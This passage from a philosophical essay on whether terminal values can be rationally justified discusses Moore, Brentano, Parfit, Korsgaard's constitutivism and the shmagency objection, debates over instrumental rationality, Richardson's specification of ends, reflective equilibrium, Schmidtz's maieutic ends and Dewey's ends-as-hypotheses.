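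Moore did not hold this view for long. Later in the same book he says that beauty nobody sees has negligible value compared with the consciousness of beauty. By 1912, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that everything good in itself involves some state of consciousness. The experiment may be harder to perform than it looks, because a reader who imagines a lovely valley that nobody sees is picturing it, and may be enjoying it too.

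The method also has to allow for what Moore calls "organic unities", wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. For example, Moore thinks that admiring a beautiful thing that really exists has more value than the admiration and the thing would have separately. Someone who considered only the parts in isolation would miss this extra value, so they have to consider the whole in isolation too. Moore does this by imagining a universe containing only a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company, none of which is real. He judges it much worse than a universe in which the scenery and the friends exist, partly because the person's beliefs are false. He concludes that the greatest goods are personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty.

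Korsgaard's distinction between final and intrinsic goods points to another limit. If Lincoln's pen were the only thing in the universe, it would have no history and would be just a pen. But in the actual world, a collector who cares about its history may still be right to want it for its own sake.

### Brentano on correct love

The philosopher Franz Brentano, whose ethics Moore admired, looked for the justification in feeling. His 1889 lecture *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* divides mental states into ideas, judgements and emotions. To have an idea of something is just to have it in mind. In a judgement we also accept or reject it, and in an emotion we love or hate it, where "love" covers every kind of liking. Brentano thinks that emotions, like judgements, can be correct or incorrect. In his view, something is true if it is correct to accept it, and good if it is correct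 to love it.

Brentano also thinks that we can sometimes tell which loves are correct. People accept many things blindly, out of habit or prejudice, but they can see for themselves that a contradiction is false. Brentano finds the same contrast among loves. A liking for some taste or smell is a blind instinct, and another species might have the opposite liking without being wrong. But he thinks that when we love knowledge for its own sake, we experience that love as correct. If a species loved error for its own sake and hated insight, we would say that it loved and hated wrongly, not just that its tastes differed from ours. Brentano therefore disagrees with Hutcheson, who thought that we could condemn a creature that approved of malice only by the standard of our own moral sense.

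Brentano's view directly answers Hume's argument that passions cannot be contrary to reason because they cannot be true or false. Brentano can agree that love is not a belief and still hold that it can be correct. He claims that this correctness justifies a terminal value. Baldwin (1999), in *La valeur intrinsèque chez Brentano et Moore*, sees the basic disagreement between the two philosophers as one about goodness. Moore holds that goodness is an abstract property that things have, whereas Brentano explains it as what merits correct love.

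Baldwin finds many advantages in Brentano's approach, but the approach depends on what "correct" means. In his 1903 review of *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, Moore objects that nobody could get the idea of good just from the experience of loving, because they would also have to perceive that the love was *right*. If a love is right because its object is good, the account is circular. If we can say nothing more about rightness, Brentano relies on self-evidence as much as Moore does, only about loves instead of things. Baldwin doubts that anyone could complete the account without explaining when our feelings are generally reliable. He thinks such an explanation would lead towards ethical naturalism, which Brentano rejected.

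### Parfit's agony argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued against subjectivists with an example on which he expected almost everyone to agree. Subjectivists hold that all of a person's reasons depend on what he now wants, or on what he would want if he knew the relevant facts and deliberated well. Williams's view of reasons is subjectivist in this sense.

Parfit imagines someone who knows that a future event will cause him a period of agony. He understands what it will be like and has deliberated without any mistake, yet he has no desire to avoid it. Nor will the agony frustrate anything else that he now wants. The argument is then short:

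1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony.
2. If subjectivism is true, this man has no such reason.
3. So subjectivism is false.

A subjectivist may object to the second premise. Agony consists partly in hating what one feels, so the man will desperately want it to stop when it comes, and this desire gives him a reason. Parfit agrees that the man will have this desire, but points out that he doesn't have it now, and subjectivists appeal to present desires. They could revise the theory to count future desires as well. But the man does not care about his future desires. If those desires give him a reason anyway, some of his reasons do not depend on what he now cares about, and the subjectivist has given up the main point of Williams's view. The subjectivist can still avoid value realism by saying that agony is bad only because the person who suffers it wants it to end.

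Another reply is that no such man exists, because anyone who vividly imagined agony would want to avoid it. This is probably true of human beings. But subjectivism is a theory of what reasons *are*, and Parfit thinks it should give the right answer about people we can only imagine. He also thinks it gives the wrong explanation in ordinary cases. We want to avoid agony because of what it is like, and our wanting to avoid it is not what makes it worth avoiding.

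That leaves the first premise, which a determined Humean will reject. He will say that the man has no reason to avoid the agony, and that we find this hard to accept because we cannot imagine being so indifferent. Parfit has no deeper premise with which to prove him wrong. Like Moore, he relies on a claim that he expects people to find true when they think about it, but it is a much easier claim to accept than one about a valley that nobody sees. (It also proves less. That a man has a reason to avoid his own agony does not settle whether he has a reason to prevent anyone else's.)

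### Conflicting intuitions and starting points

One objection to this view is that intuitions conflict. Moore and Sidgwick disagreed about beauty, and Moore later changed his mind. Brentano took the love of knowledge as a clear case of correct love, while Moore held in *Principia Ethica* that knowledge has little or no value by itself. If two careful people find opposite claims evident, at least one of them is wrong, and neither can find out which by consulting the same intuition again.

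Moore thought that many disagreements in ethics arise because people have not made clear what they are asking. Someone who thinks money is good in itself, for example, may just not have separated it from what it buys. But unclear questions can't explain every disagreement, since some readers disagreed with Moore about his two worlds, which he described about as clearly as anyone could. In practice, he did more than report what seemed evident to him. He rejected the view that only pleasure is good partly because it conflicted with more particular judgements, such as the judgement that some pleasures are bad. This is close to what philosophers now call reflective equilibrium, in which people revise general principles and particular judgements in light of each other.

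Critics also complain that calling an end self-evident only restates that one holds it. This isn't quite fair, because "pain is bad" means more than "I want to avoid pain". It also implies that someone who does not mind future agony is making a mistake. But this stronger claim seems to need more support, and "it is evident to me" seems to provide very little.

The realist replies that every kind of knowledge has starting points. Mill opens his fourth chapter by observing that the first premises of knowledge can't be proved either. Nobody can show that the senses are reliable without relying on them, or argue for the basic rules of logic without using them. A Humean who tells people to take the means to their ends would struggle to prove that rule to someone who didn't accept it. If lack of proof were enough to discredit a belief, it would discredit all of these.

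This reply is a good answer to anyone who rejects ultimate ends merely because they have no proof, but it doesn't show that our intuitions about value are as trustworthy as our eyes. Sight and touch can check each other, and a person who misjudges the height of a step will stumble. A person who doubts a basic rule of logic has to use logic to argue for his doubt. Someone who denies that unseen beauty is good isn't corrected by experience and doesn't contradict himself. We can also explain how a red tomato causes us to see red, whereas realists have had much more trouble explaining how goodness could affect what anyone thinks. Moore said that goodness, like numbers, has "being" but does not exist, and he denied that there is any supersensible world for it to exist in. The comparison with numbers makes goodness sound less mysterious, but mathematicians can settle most of their disagreements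 by proof, which isn't available for claims about ultimate ends.

Realists have a stronger case with agony, about which people hardly disagree. But a Humean would expect the same agreement, since nearly everyone wants to avoid agony, and natural selection could explain that desire whether or not agony is bad. Realists and Humeans reach different verdicts only about Parfit's imaginary man, who does not want to avoid agony.

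## The view that reason itself requires certain ends

Constitutivists look for a standard for terminal values in the nature of action. They hold that certain ends or norms (standards for what one ought to do or think) bind every agent because acting at all commits one to them. On this view, an agent who rejected such an end would be going against something she accepts whenever she acts. We could tell her that she was mistaken without relying on her other wants, as Humeans such as Williams do, or on intuitions of goodness, as realists such as Moore do.

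Korsgaard is the best-known constitutivist. In *The Sources of Normativity* she objects that realists stop the regress only by declaring that some things give us reasons and that no further question arises. She thinks we would believe this only if we were already confident that morality was justified. She starts instead from the fact that people can question their own motives.

She imagines a lawyer whose rich client has died and left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a valid later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who would spend it on beer and comic books. The lawyer could easily suppress this will. She hates injustice, but she has read Hume and believes she hates it only because unjust acts usually damage the system of justice. This one would stay secret and do only good, so she no longer sees why she should obey her disapproval. But if the thought of what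 is useful moves her, she can also ask why she should obey that feeling.

### From valuing anything to valuing everyone

Korsgaard concludes that we have to put this question to each of our motives. Her argument then goes roughly like this:

1. A person can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. While she is asking, she needs a reason.
2. A desire gives her a reason only if she endorses it on reflection, and to do that she needs some principle.
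3. Her principles express her "practical identity", a description under which she values herself, such as a mother, a friend or a citizen.
4. She can give up many of these identities, but if she gave up all of them she would have no reasons and could not act.
5. She needs an identity because she is human, a reflective animal that acts for reasons. Her particular identities can matter to her only if it matters that she is such an animal. So if she values anything, she must value her own humanity.
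6. Reasons are public, so the humanity of other people gives her reasons too. She must therefore value everyone's humanity. (This is the step most critics reject.)

Korsgaard illustrates step 5 with someone who thinks that life is meaningless without ties to a particular community. He thinks that all human beings need such ties, not only the members of his own community. He must therefore think it matters that human beings get what they need, and this is part of why his own ties matter.

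The step is still open to doubt, because a person can depend on something without valuing it. I need an appetite to enjoy my dinner, but I don't have to think that my appetite is important. A realist will add that if a friend is worth caring about because of what she is like, her value does not come from the person who cares about her.

Pain is a hard case for Korsgaard because it seems to give us a reason whether or not we endorse anything. She replies that sensations are painful partly because we are inclined to fight them. Her evidence is that lying down can help even though, she thinks, it doesn't change the sensations, and that nausea, migraine and pinpricks have little in common as sensations. She holds that pain is the *perception* of a reason, not a reason itself, and that an animal in pain perceives a threat to its own existence. But a realist can welcome this answer. An injured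 dog has not reflected on anything, so if it perceives a reason, at least one reason seems not to depend on reflection.

At step 6, Korsgaard agrees with her critics that consistency is not enough. If I value my humanity, consistency requires me to admit that your humanity gives *you* reasons in the same way, but it does not make your reasons mine, so we might remain in conflict forever. She notes that Nagel and the philosopher Alan Gewirth also argued from consistency, and that critics always raised this objection.

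Korsgaard therefore argues that reasons cannot be private in the first place. She borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that nobody could have a language that was impossible to share. If a word meant only "the sensation that makes me feel like saying this word", its user could never misuse it, so it would have no meaning. Korsgaard thinks that reasons, like meanings, are shared between people. If you call my name and I walk on, I feel that I owe you an excuse. If I am tormenting a stranger and he asks how I would like it if someone did that to me, I realise that I would think my tormentor had a reason to stop. Since I am only one person among others, I have to admit that he gives me the same reason.

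An egoist can accept much of this. He can understand why the stranger wants him to stop without having a reason to stop. If Wittgenstein's argument is sound, other people must be able to understand my reasons, but it doesn't follow that they must act on them. For example, two bidders at an auction can understand each other's reasons without having to help each other win.

### The rule that we should take the means to our ends

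Korsgaard's other argument starts from a rule that most Humeans accept, that we ought to take the means to our ends. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) complains that philosophers agree on this rule but seldom explain why it holds. The explanation can't be that we want to take the means. Finlay, in *Against All Reason*, describes the charge against Humeans this way. The rule applies whatever a person wants, so anyone who accepts it accepts at least one requirement that does not come from desire, and then has no principled ground for dismissing other such requirements. Jean Hampton argued along similar lines. According to Kong (2013), in *Hume and Practical Reason*, Hampton thought that Hume had seen the problem and had therefore rejected the means-end rule as well.

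Korsgaard argues for a stronger conclusion in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if other principles direct us to adopt certain ends. The man who wants to recover but leaves his medicine on the shelf seems to be going wrong. But if his end is whatever he wants most at the moment, as judged by what he does, then his end was to avoid the taste of the medicine, and he achieved it. On this account nobody could ever violate the requirement to take the means to their ends, so it could not guide anyone's actions. To criticise the man, we have to say that health is still his end even while he ignores it. Korsgaard takes this to mean that his end has some authority over him, because in willing it he has given himself a reason to pursue it. If so, a Humean cannot keep the requirement and also deny that there are reasons for ends.

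The argument is weakest where it moves from having an end to having a reason for it. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, observes that a would-be murderer cannot give himself a reason to poison his victim just by making the killing his goal. Yet a would-be murderer who fails to take the means to his end seems irrational in the same way as someone who fails to take the means to a good end.

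Many philosophers, including Korsgaard, therefore state the rule as a choice: take the means you believe necessary, or give up the end. The murderer can comply by dropping his plan. But a rule of this kind condemns only a combination of attitudes. It no more implies that there is a reason for the end than a rule against contradicting oneself implies that either of two conflicting beliefs is true. The argument therefore gives Humeans a norm that does not come from desire, but it doesn't yet give them a norm about which ends to have. (*The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* also objects that Korsgaard's reading of Kant confuses the norms of instrumental reasoning with those of morality.)

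### Is there such a rule?

Humeans who accept the means-end rule can say that it has a special status. Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* lists James Dreier among the philosophers who thought that practical rationality was entirely instrumental, and Dreier defends the rule in this way. Suppose a student wants to pass an exam and knows that she must take a course to do so, but this doesn't move her to take it. Giving her a further desire to do whatever serves her ends would not help, because she would have to take the means to satisfying that desire as well, and taking means is what she fails to do. Similarly, another premise won't help someone who accepts an argument's premises but will not draw the conclusion. On this view, no desire could give a person a reason unless the means-end rule already applied to her.

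Dreier's argument is a limited form of constitutivism, since it defends a rule by claiming that nobody could act for reasons without it. Humeans can also accept the argument, because the rule does not prescribe any end. A person who does not value humanity can still act for reasons.

Finlay would rather give up the rule. He proposes that a command of reason must be possible to break, and must be so evidently reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. He then tries to state the rule so that it passes both tests.

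The simplest instrumental rule tells us to do whatever is a means to something we desire. But we may be unable to do it, or may not know that it is a means, and if there are several means we need only one. Finlay also imagines a man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring and can get one only by stealing it. Reason surely does not command him to steal, so the rule must let him give up the desire instead. But someone may value world peace and believe the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. The revised rule would demand that he either start killing or stop valuing peace, which is unreasonable.

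The rule must therefore apply to ends that a person *wills*, not to everything he desires. Finlay finds it hard to say what willing is. If willing means deciding, it is over in a moment, but the rule has to keep applying afterwards. If it means actively trying, a woman who decides tonight to drive to work tomorrow does not yet will to drive there. And the closer willing is to trying, the harder it is to see how anyone could will an end without taking any means to it.

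Finlay concludes that no version passes both tests. He agrees with Korsgaard that the means-end rule would need other rational norms, but he uses this as an argument against the rule. His position is consistent, and it is closer to Hume's than many modern Humeans' positions are. Its drawback is that he has to say the man with the medicine either does not really will his recovery or violates no command of reason when he ignores the medicine.

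Raz can still call the man irrational. He separates reasons from rationality, which philosophers tend to conflate. We have reasons to take the means to whatever is worth doing, whether or not it is our end. In Raz's example, Annabel cares only about her career and not at all about feeding her two-year-old child. She still has a reason to feed the child, and so she has a reason to buy food. Rationality concerns how well a person responds to what she takes to be reasons. Someone who fails to take the means to her ends is responding badly, but Raz denies that this is a special kind of failure. Weakness of will or chronic dithering can make a person fail to pursue an end she has, and can also make her fail to adopt an end she believes she should adopt.

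Sobel (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, accepts the separation but thinks that Raz gives up the idea of instrumental rationality too quickly. A ditherer who adopts no ends may be frustrating an end she already has, such as not wasting time. Even if she isn't, we could widen the idea to cover every failure to follow one's own advice, about ends as well as means. Sobel compares following bad advice of one's own faithfully to making a logically valid argument from false premises.

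Sobel's reply seems right, and it limits what Korsgaard can derive from the means-end rule. A person who does not follow her own advice about ends goes wrong by her own standards, whatever they are. Reason therefore constrains which ends she adopts, but only after she has judged that she should adopt them. Raz can criticise Annabel for not caring about her child only because he is a realist about what is worth caring about.

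### Ends that reason leaves open

Most terminal values are optional. In *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, Reath asks how reason could be involved in adopting ends such as learning to bake bread, improving one's Italian or having children. Most Kantians agree that reason does not require any particular end of this kind, and that such ends appeal to us because of our interests. Korsgaard herself traces the appeal to human nature rather than to reason.

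Reath divides the adoption of an end into two parts. In the "evaluative moment", a person judges whether the end is worth choosing. She should examine its merits critically and say what seems to count in its favour. Her judgements should be stable over time, and she should check them against other people's. In the "moment of commitment", she makes the end her own. Her commitment gives her an additional reason to pursue it, which lasts until she changes her mind. Someone who has decided to learn Italian has a reason to find time for it that she did not have when Italian was only an attractive possibility.

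A realist could accept this procedure as a reliable way of finding out what is valuable. Reath makes the bolder claim that following the procedure correctly is what *makes* something a good reason, so there is no separate fact about value to discover. This lets him say that some ends are worth choosing and others are not, without appealing to Moore's self-evident goods.

But the procedure may not decide much on its own. Rawls's grass-counter can explain what he likes about counting grass, and he may go on liking it for years. He fails only when he checks his judgement against that of other people, who see no point in it. If their lack of interest is enough to condemn his end, the standard comes from what most people happen to care about, and a Humean can explain that. If they also have to be right that counting grass is pointless, Reath needs to say what makes them right, and it can't just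 be that they followed the same procedure and got a different answer.

### Could someone refuse to be an agent?

David Enoch's objection applies to every form of constitutivism. The rules of chess tell a player how to move her knight, but they give no reason to move it that way to someone who doesn't care about playing chess. Enoch thinks the same is true of acting. Korsgaard holds that every action aims at "self-constitution", which is roughly making oneself into a unified agent. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who does things very like actions but lacks this aim. If we tell him that he is not really an agent, he will say that we can classify him as we like and that he is happy as he is. To persuade him, we would need to give him a reason to be an agent, and that reason could not come from the aims of agency, which he does not share.

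Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that acting differs from playing chess. A person can stop playing chess and ask whether the game is worth playing, but nobody can stop being an agent and ask whether agency is worthwhile, because asking for reasons and weighing them is something that agents do. Chess is also only one activity among many, whereas everyone who takes up or gives up any activity is acting. Even someone deciding whether to kill herself is exercising agency, because she is looking for a good enough reason and will have to choose the means if she finds one. Ferrero therefore thinks that the shmagent is already an agent if he is really arguing with us, and is no threat to constitutivism if he is only making the sounds of someone arguing.

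Enoch also suggests that even if the shmagent can't leave the game, he might play it half-heartedly, without accepting its aims as his own. Ferrero answers that we understand this in the case of chess because someone can merely pretend to play, for example if a gunman is forcing him to. But people pretend on purpose, so a person who pretended to be an agent would be an agent.

This is a good reply to someone who claims to argue from outside agency. It does not show that agency is worth having, and Ferrero does not claim that it does. He says that an agent who asks whether she has a reason to be one must use the standards of agency to answer, and that the answer may not be yes. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, thinks that constitutivists do not need a guarantee that it will be, because agency could be the source of our reasons even if we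 had no reason to be agents. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which moves are legal whether or not anyone has a reason to play.

A more serious limit of the reply is that Ferrero shows only that nobody who argues can avoid agency in a very general sense, meaning the capacity to act on reasons and to discuss them with others. Korsgaard's argument also requires agents to have practical identities, to value their own humanity and to share one another's reasons, which is much more. Ferrero allows that someone could reject self-constitution and be rejecting only Korsgaard's account of what agency is. Such a person could argue with us without contradicting himself. Each thing Korsgaard adds to the general idea of agency therefore needs a defence beyond the fact that nobody can step outside agency.

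### How much the argument would require

Korsgaard agrees with Kant that a free will must follow some law and must choose that law for itself. Her argument before step 6 establishes only this much, and leaves open what the law is. Someone could adopt the law of acting on whatever she desires at the moment, or of serving her own interests over her whole life. Morality requires a law that all rational beings could agree to act on together, and Korsgaard says she needs a further argument to show that a free will must adopt such a law.

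The test of whether we could will something as a law applies to an action together with its purpose, not to the purpose alone, so it can forbid one way of pursuing an end without forbidding the end itself. In an example Korsgaard takes from Plato, I may keep my own weapon because I want it, but it would be wrong to keep yours just because I want it, although my purpose is the same. But I may keep yours because you have gone mad and might hurt someone.

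If all six steps succeed, every agent has at least one terminal value that she cannot consistently reject, the value of humanity in herself and in others. Galahad's wish to destroy all Paraguayans would conflict with this value, and so would preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. But most questions about terminal values would remain open. Valuing humanity doesn't settle whether beauty that nobody sees is worth wanting, or whether to spend one's life on music or mathematics, and a man who respects everyone he meets can still spend his evenings counting blades of grass. Korsgaard adds that the value of humanity need not always outweigh a person's other commitments, and she postpones the question of how to resolve conflicts between them.

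Other constitutivist arguments may establish even less. David Velleman thinks that the aim of agency is to understand oneself, and Paakkunainen points out that an agent could satisfy a norm based on this aim without living a moral life. Korsgaard's own argument has a similar limit if step 6 fails, because Galahad would then have to value his own humanity but could go on hating Paraguayans.

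## The view that ends are justified by fit and by experience

Even if reason requires everyone to value humanity, people still have to decide what else to live for, and they give reasons for these decisions. One man drops an ambition because pursuing it would mean losing his friends. Another takes up teaching for the money and finds he would do it without pay. Some philosophers think reasons like these can justify a terminal value, without appeal to self-evident goods or to ends that bind every agent. In their view, a person has reason to keep a terminal value if it fits with her other values and she still thinks it worthwhile after living by it.

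### Deliberating about what an end consists in

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor a statesman about whether to produce law and order. This sounds like Hume's view, but many of Aristotle's admirers have tried to show that he meant something else. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, explains that their argument depends on the Greek phrase often translated as "means". The phrase literally refers to things that contribute or pertain to an end, which could include what counts as achieving the end.

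The philosopher David Wiggins defended this reading in the 1970s. He pointed out that people often start with a vague description of what they want, such as an interesting holiday or a satisfying profession. They then have to decide what would satisfy that description, and they can't do this just by studying causes. If a woman who wants an interesting holiday decides to walk across Crete, the walk is the holiday rather than a cause of it.

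Cammack lists Aurel Kolnai, who wrote the paper *Deliberation Is of Ends*, among the writers who think that a person can take an end for granted in one deliberation and question it in another. For example, a doctor treating a patient does not ask whether to heal, but years earlier she may have asked whether to become a doctor.

Cammack thinks this is a poor interpretation of Aristotle. He repeatedly distinguishes deliberating about the end from deliberating about what contributes to it, and it is hard to see what the first could mean if deciding what counts as the end is only a case of the second. When he discusses what happiness consists in, he uses verbs for searching, defining and examining, but not the verb for deliberating. She argues that he regarded deliberation as only one part of reasoning, the part concerned with practical matters in our power. We can deliberate about our city's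 finances but not about the solstices, the constitution of Scythia or the spelling of a word. On her reading, Aristotle thought that nature sets our ends, so they are not in our power and we do not deliberate about them, but we can still reason about them in other ways.

People seem to reason about what their ends consist in. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, doubts that this amounts to reasoning about the ends themselves. A man who wants some exercise can deliberate about whether to run two miles or ride his stationary bicycle without asking whether to exercise. This is a fair point about exercise, because the man already knows well enough what exercise is, but it is less convincing for an end as vague as living a good life. Someone who has decided what a good life would consist in has settled much of what she will aim at, although she has still not asked why she should want a good life.

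### Specification

Henry Richardson developed this idea into a theory of how to reason about terminal values. His method is specification, which means making more precise what would count as achieving a vague end. To keep a person from making an end precise in any way she likes, Richardson (1986), in *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, says she should choose the version that makes all her ends fit together best. She also needs trained perception of her situation, which helps her notice which of her ends it affects.

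The introduction to *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) starts with the decision to have children. Many couples never deliberate about it, because they think of children as a natural part of marriage. But a professional in a rich country may stop at one child because she worries about pollution, and a poor woman elsewhere may refuse to bring a child into a world she finds cruel and unjust. Both women are judging a possible end by other things they care about.

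An example shows how specification can resolve a conflict. Suppose a violinist wants to be a devoted parent and an excellent musician, each for its own sake. She first thinks that a devoted parent is home every evening and that an excellent musician is a soloist who tours 150 nights a year, so she can't be both. She could give up one end, or she could decide how much each matters to her and choose the outcome with the highest utility. Either way, she would be assuming that she had described her ends correctly.

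Suppose she instead asks what each end amounts to. She realises that she got her picture of a great musician from a teacher who toured. She most admires the playing of string quartets who have rehearsed the same pieces together for years, and she has never cared much about applause. So she decides that musical excellence means playing chamber music as well as she can. She then thinks about her father, who worked some evenings but knew all her friends and always listened to her. She decides that being a devoted parent means knowing her son well and being someone he can rely on, which requires her to be at home most evenings but not all of them. She joins a quartet in her city that plays twenty concerts a year elsewhere, and the two ends no longer conflict.

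This only works if the new ends are still versions of the old ones. Playing chamber music superbly is one way of being an excellent musician. But if the violinist had decided that musical excellence meant singing her son to sleep, she would have removed the conflict only by dropping one of her ends and keeping its name. The new versions also have to fit with everything else she wants. For example, she may need an income, or may not want to let down three colleagues by missing rehearsals whenever her son has a cold.

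The violinist now has reasons for a terminal value. If someone asks why she wants to play in a quartet and not as a soloist, she can say that quartet playing is what she admired all along, and that it leaves room for her son. Yet she does not play quartets as a *means* to being a good mother. Quartet playing is a form of the excellence she admires, and this seems to count in favour of wanting it, even though it is not a fact about what quartet playing leads to. If it does count, Hume's regress argument relies on a false premise, that all reasons concern what things lead to.

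The method can fail. If the violinist had most admired the sound of a single violin against a full orchestra in a great hall, she might have found no version of her end that left her enough time at home, and would have had to give something up. The method also risks self-deception, since people who badly want a conflict to go away are likely to find a description of their ends that removes it.

A Humean can accept nearly all of this. Williams himself counted deciding what would make for an entertaining evening as a kind of sound deliberation. But Richardson also applies the method to ultimate ends. He thinks that in the *Ethics* Aristotle works out what happiness is in much the same way, by finding an account that fits the rest of what we think about how to live. He sketches a Kantian version as well, in which some of the ends that must fit together are obligatory.

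### Justification by mutual support

If a person's ends support one another, her reasons for them seem circular, and the ancient sceptics would not accept circular reasoning as a justification. Defenders of mutual support reply that the sceptics were wrong to think of justification as a linear chain of reasons.

The best-known account of mutual support is reflective equilibrium, the method Moore came close to using. John Rawls set it out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Someone begins with the moral judgements she is most confident about, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, looks for general principles that explain them, and adjusts both until they agree. Rawls compared this with Nelson Goodman's account of how we justify rules of inference, in which we give up a rule if it leads to a conclusion we can't accept and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change.

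Rawls was writing about justice, but people can reason about their own ends in the same way. A man may believe that only achievement makes a life worthwhile, and then notice that he doesn't think any less of his mother's life since she retired. He can decide that her life is worse than he had thought, or that other things also make a life worthwhile. He will probably change the principle, because he is surer about his mother's life. In another case, he might keep the principle and give up a hobby that he can no longer defend.

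Mutual support is more like a crossword than a circular argument. Each answer in a crossword makes the answers that cross it more likely to be right, and a solver can rub out any of them. But a crossword also has clues, and without them a solver could fill the grid in many ways. In reflective equilibrium, the judgements that a person starts out confident about must serve as the clues. Critics reply that people can be just as confident about their prejudices.

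In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky (2008) defends a similar idea about beliefs. He expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far. If someone asks why the future should resemble the past, he can say that such predictions have usually worked, but then he is relying on the past again.

Yudkowsky uses an urn to show that evidence alone can't settle the matter. Suppose someone draws nine balls from it, three red and six white. If the maker of the urn fixed the chance of drawing red by picking a number at random between 0 and 1, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn started with ten red and ten white balls, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is 7/11. The same nine draws support different predictions, depending on what one believed about the urn beforehand. Yudkowsky also imagines creatures who think that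 the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. Their rule always fails, but they keep using it because they take its past failures as a reason to expect it to work next time.

He continues to examine his own rule rather than take it on faith, asking how well it has worked and whether evolution is likely to have produced a brain that reasons reliably. He has to use that same brain to answer, and he says that there is no argument one could explain to a rock. But he thinks this is very different from refusing to examine an assumption at all, because a principle can fail an examination in which one uses it. People who lose their religion, for example, start to doubt while they still believe, perhaps because they notice that nobody is answering their prayers.

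Yudkowsky denies that this makes every circular argument acceptable. He imagines a sheet of paper with two statements on it, one that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Someone who accepted the first statement would have to accept the second, but nothing would explain how the paper came to be right about helium. We can, however, explain how human brains became fairly good at prediction, since natural selection would have eliminated brains that were hopeless at it.

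Only part of this argument carries over to terminal values. A woman who wonders whether she cares too much about success has to judge by her other values, and she may well decide that she does. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks she could question her values only from a standpoint outside all of them. But Yudkowsky trusts his reasoning partly because he can explain how his brain came to form true beliefs. It is much harder to explain how our terminal values came to be the right ones, since evolution would have given us many of them whether or not they were right. He also says that the point of examining our principles is "to win" and not just to be consistent. Winning mostly means getting things right when we examine beliefs, but a woman examining her terminal values is still trying to decide what would count as winning.

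### Ends that give us other ends

Schmidtz argues that even ordinary reasoning about means can justify the choice of a terminal value. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants to settle on a career but has no idea what she wants to do with her life. She decides to become a surgeon and pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls settling on a career a "maieutic" end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. Kate's choice of surgery was rational because it achieved her goal of settling on a career.

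Schmidtz argues that surgery can be an end for Kate even if she chose it in order to settle on a career, because a person's reasons for *choosing* an end can differ from her reasons for *pursuing* it. He may have cultivated his love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but that doesn't mean he will stop wanting to write when he retires. Kate has already settled on a career, so she can't still be trying to do that. If she had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason to go on once she stopped caring about prestige. She may still value having a career without pursuing one, just as he values his car but would only need to chase it if it rolled away.

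A sceptic can now ask why Kate should want a career in the first place. Schmidtz answers in three steps:

1. A career gives her something to live for, and finding things to live for is a maieutic end that covers all the narrower ones, such as choosing a career or a spouse.
2. Having something to live for strengthens her will to survive, and so makes her more likely to survive.
3. Survival starts out as a biological instinct, but once she has patients and a family to live for, she also needs to survive for their sake.

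The chain is now circular. Being a surgeon gives Kate something to live for, which helps her survive, and surviving lets her go on being a surgeon. Schmidtz thinks the circle is harmless because its links have empirical content. For example, people with something to live for might turn out not to be more likely to survive.

Williams had written that at least one reason must stand without support from a further reason. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that nobody could ask what to care about unless she already cared about something. Schmidtz agrees with Frankfurt that we have to start somewhere, but says that a starting point can be a launching pad, which serves its purpose by being left behind. Survival is one possible launching pad, but a wish to be happy or to avoid boredom could also lead someone to look for things to live for. He admits that his argument has no starting point for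 a person who has neither a desire to live nor any other desire that could play the same role.

Schmidtz claims only that terminal values can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se", which seriously limits his conclusion. Rawls's grass-counter may have been right to take up counting if it gave him something to live for, but that doesn't show that grass is worth counting. A set of ends can keep a person alive and busy, and each can help her pursue the others, without any of them being worth pursuing.

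The theory still lets us criticise some ends. Schmidtz imagines a chess grandmaster who is completely satisfied with his life, but only because his devotion to chess has destroyed his ability to care about anything else. He has something to live for, but he might have had much more, and if he ever tires of chess he will have nothing. We can make the same criticism of a contented grass-counter, whom the Humean could only call sad or baffling. A drug addict is worse off, because the drug damages his ability to pursue anything and other people cannot depend on him.

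Kate also loves playing jazz guitar, but all her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her the sense of competence that surgery does. Importance is only one consideration. A man who finds trying to end world hunger overwhelming may get more to live for from coaching children's football. Schmidtz gives no formula for weighing these considerations. Sometimes no option is clearly best, and a person should then choose one and hope to grow into it, just as someone who needs to drive eventually picks a car.

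### Dewey on ends as hypotheses

If Kate has to choose before she knows what surgery is like, she may find out later that she chose badly. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, thought that all ends are open to correction in this way. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he treats an end as a kind of hypothesis. A person facing a difficulty forms an idea of a result that would resolve it, which Dewey calls an "end-in-view", and uses this idea to guide her actions. As she acts, she finds out what she has to give up for the result and what else it brings, and she can revise her end. Someone who has worked for years towards a promotion may learn that the new job consists mostly of disciplining her former friends, and decide that she really wanted recognition for her work.

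This makes a judgement about what to want much like a judgement of fact, since both can turn out to be wrong. Henry Waldgrave Stuart had argued for a similar conclusion in *Valuation as a Logical Process*, an essay in a collection Dewey edited in 1903. He held that we reach judgements of value by essentially the same kind of logical process we use to establish physical facts.

Dewey illustrates his argument with a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb about the discovery of roast pork. A house burned down with pigs inside. While searching the ruins, the owners touched the roasted pigs and put their burned fingers in their mouths to cool them. They liked the taste so much that from then on they built houses, shut pigs in them, and burned the houses down.

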